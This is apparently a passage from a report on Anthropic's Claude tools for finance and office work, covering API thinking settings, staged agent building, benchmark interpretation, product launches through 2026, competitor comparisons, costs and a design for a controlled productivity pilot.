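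Sonnet 4.6 supports both adaptive thinking and a fixed thinking budget, but Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes the fixed budget as deprecated on that model, and Claude 4.7 and later models reject it. Adaptive thinking is therefore the better choice for new programs. The `max_tokens` setting still puts a hard limit on each response, including the thinking, so a low limit can cut off the answer.

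It's best to choose one effort level for each conversation. In an example from Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, changing from medium to low effort made the API reprocess 3,546 cached tokens. On some newer models, a beta option lets developers change the effort for a single message without this problem.

### Building a research assistant in stages

Suppose the firm wants an assistant that follows the retailer and its competitors for six weeks. It has 60 tools, including estimates, filings, web search and the firm's own forecasts. The developer could turn on every feature at once, but would then find it hard to tell which one had caused a wrong answer. This order adds the features with the most lasting errors last:

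1. **Write clear tool descriptions, turn on prompt caching and choose an effort level.** Run a set of typical questions and record the cost, the tools that Claude chose and any failed calls. Anthropic's *Manage tool context* also recommends starting with caching, which costs 25% extra when the API first stores the text but pays for itself after two reuses.
2. **Add tool search.** Sixty tools are well above the level at which Claude starts to choose badly. Keep the estimates and filings tools loaded, because most questions need them, and defer the rest.
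3. **Add examples to the tools that still fail.** The logs might show that Claude often gets the estimates tool's dates wrong but has no trouble with the filings tool.
4. **Use scripts for bulky results.** A weekly comparison of every competitor's estimates is a good candidate, as is filtered web search.
5. **Add compaction once sessions get long.** Test it by asking for figures from early in the conversation and checking their periods and definitions. In programs built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for developers, Claude also has to search again for any tools that it found in the summarised part.
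6. **Add memory last.** A bad summary affects one session, but a bad note can affect all six weeks. Start with a few facts that an analyst has approved, such as each company's year end, and let Claude add its own notes once the review process works. Then have it save important figures before each compaction. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, does something similar by warning the model to save what it needs first, as UK AISI's *Compaction* explains.

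## Judging whether the features suit an organisation's office and finance work

The February release best suits firms whose analysts work in Excel with data they already license, and companies that want to build their own assistant through the API. Anthropic said this about the companies building assistants, but only hinted at it for the firms using Excel.

### Whom the release was for

In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6*, Anthropic told Excel users that Claude could now work with "the other tools you use day-to-day", then gave six financial data providers as examples. Few people outside finance use Moody's or PitchBook every day. The examples don't include an accounting package or a customer database, which suggests that Anthropic had bankers and investment analysts in mind. The terms also suggest this, because the add-in needs a paid Claude plan and most of the data needs a separate licence,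 so an analyst whose employer already pays for the data gains the most.

Anthropic stressed price to developers. ITPro's *Anthropic promises ‘Opus-level’ reasoning with new Claude Sonnet 4.6 model* highlighted the company's claim that API costs were low enough for businesses to use the model to power their own products.

One such product, Shortcut, is built on Claude but competes with Anthropic's add-in, and it narrowly beat Claude in Wall Street Prep's Apple exercise. In a case study, Anthropic reports that Shortcut has over 100,000 users at more than 1,000 companies, and that its maker processed almost half a trillion tokens in January 2026. That is about five million tokens per user, which would cost $15 at Sonnet 4.6's input price without caching. Many of those users may have been inactive that month, so an active user could cost much more. The case study also shows an advantage of building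 on the API, as Shortcut's benchmark score rose from 7.29 to 8.08 out of 10 when its maker switched to Opus 4.6 without changing its prompts.

### What the benchmarks can tell a buyer

Anthropic supported its claims about office work with two benchmarks, and its announcement also includes results from customers:

| Test | Design | Result for Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | An AI judge compares two models' work on tasks from 44 occupations | 1,633, against 1,606 for Opus 4.6 |
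| Finance Agent v1.1 | Questions for a junior analyst, which the model researches in company filings and on the web | 63.3%, against 60.1% for Opus 4.6 |
| OfficeQA | Questions about a large archive of US Treasury documents | Level with Opus 4.6, with no score given |
| Box's own test | Questions that need heavy reasoning about real business documents | 15 points above Sonnet 4.5 |

GDPval-AA scores work like chess ratings. If one model's rating is d points higher, its expected share of wins is:

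Share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 27-point gap corresponds to an expected win rate of 54%, so the judge would prefer Opus 4.6's work almost half the time. A rating also can't show whether either piece of work was good enough to send to a client. Using an AI judge is another weakness, since Krumdick and colleagues found that an AI grader scored AI-built financial models more generously than human experts did.

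Finance Agent has about 500 questions, so the margin of error on Sonnet's 3.2-point lead is up to six points, and the two models are best treated as tied here too. The tie is still useful to know about because Sonnet 4.6 costs 40% less per token. But Sonnet failed more than a third of the questions, and a firm would need to find out which answers were wrong.

Scores on this benchmark have risen unevenly. Anthropic reported 55.3% for Sonnet 4.5 in October 2025. By May 2026, Opus 4.7 led with 64.37%, according to Anthropic's *Agents for financial services*. That was only about one point above Sonnet 4.6's result in February. These comparisons are rough because Vals AI has revised the test and Anthropic didn't always specify the version.

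Newer Claude models have improved much more on Vals AI's Excel modelling benchmark, but even the best system failed most tasks in Poeltl and colleagues' stricter test.

Box, which sells software for storing and managing business documents, tested Sonnet 4.6 on the kind of material its customers keep. Anthropic published only the overall gain, without Box's starting score or the number of questions. A rise from 80% to 95% would leave one answer in 20 wrong, while a rise from 50% to 65% would leave seven in 20 wrong. Anthropic also didn't publish the results for each industry, so a law firm or hospital can't tell whether Claude improved on documents like its own.

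Anthropic also chose which customers to quote. One reported 94% on an insurance benchmark for computer use, and another reported a "significant jump" on a financial benchmark. Both results may well be accurate, but Anthropic would be unlikely to quote a customer whose test went badly.

These results are little help in judging the Excel connectors. Finance Agent uses public sources, so it doesn't test whether a model would pick the right measure from FactSet. The scores also leave out the time a person needs to check the answers, which often determines whether the tool is worth having.

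### What Anthropic has added since February

According to Anthropic's release notes, its Excel and PowerPoint add-ins began sharing one conversation on 11 March 2026. An analyst who had valued a company in Excel could now have Claude put the summary into a client presentation without explaining the work again.

The same update brought skills to the add-ins. Anthropic's *Advancing Claude for Excel and PowerPoint* lists ready-made skills for auditing a model, comparing companies, cleaning data, and filling in templates for valuations and three-statement models. For a larger firm, skills may matter more than the shared conversation, because every analyst can run the same checks if the firm's best reviewer turns a checking procedure into a skill.

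In May, the Excel, PowerPoint and Word add-ins became generally available, and an Outlook version entered beta. Anthropic's *Collaborate with Claude across Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook* says that if a user changes an assumption in Excel, the chart in PowerPoint and the number in the Word memo update too. This prevents a common error, in which the presentation and the model show different prices. But a mistake in the model can also reach the client's documents sooner, so the organisation should review the Excel file before the other files are updated.

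Anthropic also released ten agent templates for finance in May. Some do analysts' work, such as drafting pitchbooks or updating models after earnings announcements. Others do back-office work, such as reconciling ledgers, closing the monthly accounts, and checking new customers' identities. A firm can run them alongside an employee or overnight on Anthropic's platform. New connectors included ones for Guidepoint and Third Bridge, which supply interviews with industry experts, and SS&C Intralinks, which hosts confidential deal documents.

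Claude for Financial Advisors followed on 14 September. Blanco's *Anthropic lanza Claude para asesores financieros* (2026) lists eight skills and connectors to eleven companies, including BlackRock, Vanguard and Charles Schwab. The product prepares advisers for client meetings, reviews portfolios and handles follow-up work. *Anthropic进军金融顾问市场！推出新款Claude工具 对接贝莱德等机构* (2026), from the Chinese news service 财联社, reports that Jonathan Pelosi, who runs Anthropic's financial services business, said clients would not get investment advice directly from Claude.

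At launch, Schwab was the only partner that held clients' assets (Salinger, 2026, *Claude has entered the chat. Will tens of thousands of RIAs reply?*). Anthropic added more partners on 27 October (Rogers, 2026, *Anthropic extends reach into advisory industry with slew of new partners*). The product's coverage still has gaps, so advisers who use a custodian other than Schwab should check what Claude can reach.

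On 10 November, Anthropic launched its own spreadsheet, Claude Sheets. *Claude Whiteboards, Claude Sheets, and Claude Data* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as a beta for all paid plans, in which Claude can build tabs, formulas and dropdowns from a prompt and outline each of its edits. Colleagues can work on the same sheet. Its functions are simple for now, and Anthropic directs users to Excel for anything more advanced.

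### The choices a buyer has now

| Product | Price | Outside data | Administration | If the firm leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Excel | Any paid Claude plan | Connectors, with the firm's own data licences | Claude's settings, or the firm's cloud provider | Keeps ordinary Excel files |
| Claude inside Microsoft Copilot | Microsoft 365 Copilot subscription | Sources the firm has set up in Copilot | Microsoft's settings | Keeps ordinary Excel files |
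| Claude Sheets | Any paid Claude plan | Connectors in the Claude app | On by default for Team; varies on Enterprise | Must export to .xlsx or CSV |
| ChatGPT for Financial Services | A version of OpenAI's business product | Some financial data built in | Controls for sensitive deal documents | Keeps exported files |
| Gemini in Google Sheets | Part of Google Workspace business plans | Mainly the firm's Google files | Google Workspace settings | Must export to .xlsx or CSV |

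Copilot customers can use Claude models in Excel without buying a Claude subscription. This suits an IT department that already manages Copilot and doesn't want another supplier. But the same model can behave differently in another product, because its tools and instructions depend on the product. The connectors that analysts have switched on belong to their Claude accounts, so a firm shouldn't assume that they will work in Copilot. It should run the same task in Copilot and Claude in Excel before paying for both.

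Claude Sheets suits a hiring budget or campaign tracker that a team wants to edit together, but it is a poor choice for a valuation that others must be able to audit in Excel. For anyone who plans to move a sheet later, .xlsx is a better choice than CSV, which keeps only the values from one tab and loses the formulas. Administrators also need to know that Claude Sheets is already on for Team plans, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Adds Shared Team Tools as Claude Data Leaves Beta* (2026) reports.

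OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for financial services is the closest rival for investment banks. *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI developed it with Morgan Stanley and promotes it as "the one product" big banks will ever need. According to *OpenAI推出金融版ChatGPT，瞄准华尔街初级银行家“饭碗”* (财联社, 2026), it runs on GPT-6 Astra and lets users trace figures to the original regulatory filings. In a demonstration, it analysed a takeover target and produced a presentation in a bank's own format. OpenAI declined to say which banks had signed up.

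The two companies differ mainly in how they supply data. OpenAI includes some data from Daloopa, PitchBook and LSEG News, while Anthropic expects customers to have their own licences. OpenAI's bundle is simpler for a firm without licences, but less useful to one that already pays for full licences. LSEG News is not the same as LSEG's estimates, so a buyer should list the exact figures its analysts use and ask whether each one is included.

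Excel add-ins don't work in Google Sheets. For firms that use Sheets, Gemini is the obvious choice because it is already built in, but Shortcut also works there, and Anthropic now offers Claude for Google Workspace.

For any of these products, lock-in comes less from the files than from the setup around them, such as connectors, skills and prompts. Connectors use MCP, an open standard, and Anthropic made its skills format an open standard in December 2025. A firm could therefore move much of its setup to another supplier, but it would have to retest every prompt and skill because a different model may follow the same instructions differently.

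### Adoption and measured productivity

The evidence that Claude saves office workers time is weak. In Anthropic's May announcements, customers describe a "step-change in efficiency" and faster first drafts of complex models, but none gives the hours saved or the number of errors. ServiceNow, which makes business software, reported that its staff were adopting the add-ins rapidly, but gave no figure either.

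The clearest adoption figure in those announcements is for Claude Code, a different product. Walleye Capital, a hedge fund, said that all 400 of its employees use it. That shows enthusiasm at one unusual firm, but it isn't evidence that Claude improves Excel work. Shortcut's 100,000 users are better evidence of demand for a spreadsheet assistant, though a user count doesn't show whether they saved time.

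Even the customers' praise is mostly for first drafts, and Krumdick and colleagues showed in their test that fixing a quick first draft can take longer than rebuilding it.

### The case against buying, and the replies

One objection is that review takes too long, because a senior employee may end up checking work that a junior one used to get right. Anthropic replies that users should review and approve everything anyway, which is sensible but doesn't make the review any shorter. A better reply is that checking time varies a lot by task, so a firm can start with work that is quick to check.

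Small firms pay too much for an Enterprise plan. Cohen (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Enterprise plan urged for advisors in Claude roll-out* that the plan costs $20 per user per month, with a 20-seat minimum and usage charged separately. Aaron Steinberg, who runs a consultancy for advisers, calculated that a ten-person firm would pay $8,400 to $14,400 a year, based on what Steinberg called Anthropic's own estimate of $70 to $120 per user per month. Setup and training would cost extra.

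Even with the 20-seat minimum, a small firm may be bothered less by the size of the bill than by how hard it is to predict. A ten-person firm would pay $400 a month for 20 seats, or $40 per person. If the total came to $70 per person, that would leave $30 each for usage. At Sonnet 4.6's prices, a question about the 25,000-token retailer workbook costs about eight cents, so $30 would pay for roughly 360 such questions. Long conversations and more expensive models would use up the money faster.

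**Client data leaves the firm.** A co-founder of Wealth.com, one of the partners in the advisers' product, told Cohen that Anthropic encourages advisers to use Enterprise plans for their extra privacy and security. Those protections answer part of the objection, but the advice also pushes small firms towards the plan that suits them least. Tyrone Ross, who runs one firm on individual plans and another on an Enterprise plan, doubted that the product would work well for small advisers without Enterprise. A firm can also send requests through its own cloud provider, but it then loses some features.

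**Depending on one supplier is a real risk.** On 12 June 2026, three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic suspended access to it, and restored it on 1 July. A firm that had built its month-end process around that model would have had to switch in the middle of a reporting period. Other Claude models remained available, so work could have continued after the firm tested a replacement. Using Claude through another company's cloud helps if Anthropic's own service fails, but may not if Anthropic withdraws the model everywhere.

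Even without a suspension, Anthropic replaced Sonnet 4.6 after about four months and its successor after another three. A new model may be better on average and still break a skill that worked before. The firm should keep a small set of tasks for testing each new model, and have at least one person who can do the work without Claude.

### A pilot with a control group

A firm can settle most of these arguments by testing Claude on its own work. Suppose its 12 analysts update financial models of 24 companies every quarter, and it wants to know whether Claude makes those updates faster without making them worse.

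1. **Test one kind of work.** If the pilot mixes formatting with modelling, a large saving on one can hide a loss on the other.
2. **Have two analysts do each update, one with Claude and one without.** Decide at random who gets Claude. Each analyst does four updates, two of them with Claude, and never works on the same company twice.
3. **Train everyone first.** Allow a week of practice that doesn't count. Then keep the same model for the whole pilot, which Enterprise administrators can enforce with a beta setting.
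4. **Give both groups the same sources.** If only the Claude group has FactSet, the pilot tests FactSet as well.
5. **Time everything.** Include writing prompts, waiting, checking, the reviewer's work and repairs.
6. **Hide the method from the reviewer.** Delete any Claude Log sheet and comments that reveal it. The reviewer should compare every workbook with the filing and count material errors, such as a wrong period or anything that changes the main result by more than 1%.
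7. **Record use and cost.** Anthropic's Analytics API shows activity for each person and application by day, which also reveals whether anyone in the control group used Claude. Eligible Enterprise customers can tag a project to track most of its spending.

The results might look like this, in invented average minutes per update:

| | Without Claude | With Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the update | 150 | 40 |
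| Analyst's own checks | 30 | 60 |
| Reviewer's time | 30 | 40 |
| Repairs | 10 | 25 |
| **Total** | **220** | **165** |

Preparation time fell by 73%, but total time fell by 25%. A firm that timed only the first draft would expect almost three times the real saving. Doing each update twice would add 66 to 88 hours of work to the pilot, which is a lot for 12 people but worth it to avoid a bad decision for the whole firm.

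The firm should set its threshold before it sees the results. A reasonable one has three parts:

- Total time falls by at least 20% on average, and the margin of error rules out no saving at all.
- Workbooks made with Claude have no more material errors than the others.
- The time saved is worth more than Claude costs.

The margin of error depends on how much the saving varies between companies. If the standard deviation is 40 percentage points, the margin for 24 pairs is about 17 points. With a measured saving of 25%, the true saving could be anywhere from 8% to 42%, which passes the first part. With only eight companies, the margin would be about 33 points, so the same result would be very weak evidence of a saving.

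The third part is hard for this firm to meet. If an analyst's time costs $100 an hour, saving 55 minutes is worth about $92. At $120 a month, the top of the range for advisers, a Claude seat would cost $360 a quarter, so each analyst would need to do about four updates a quarter to cover it, but each does only two. The firm could buy seats for six analysts and give them all the updates, or find other tasks where Claude saves time and run the same test on those.

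One quarter is too short to establish the error rate. Even if the reviewer finds no material errors in 24 workbooks made with Claude, the true rate could be as high as 12%. A firm that goes ahead should therefore continue the full review for the next few quarters, keep counting errors, and repeat part of the pilot when Anthropic changes the model.
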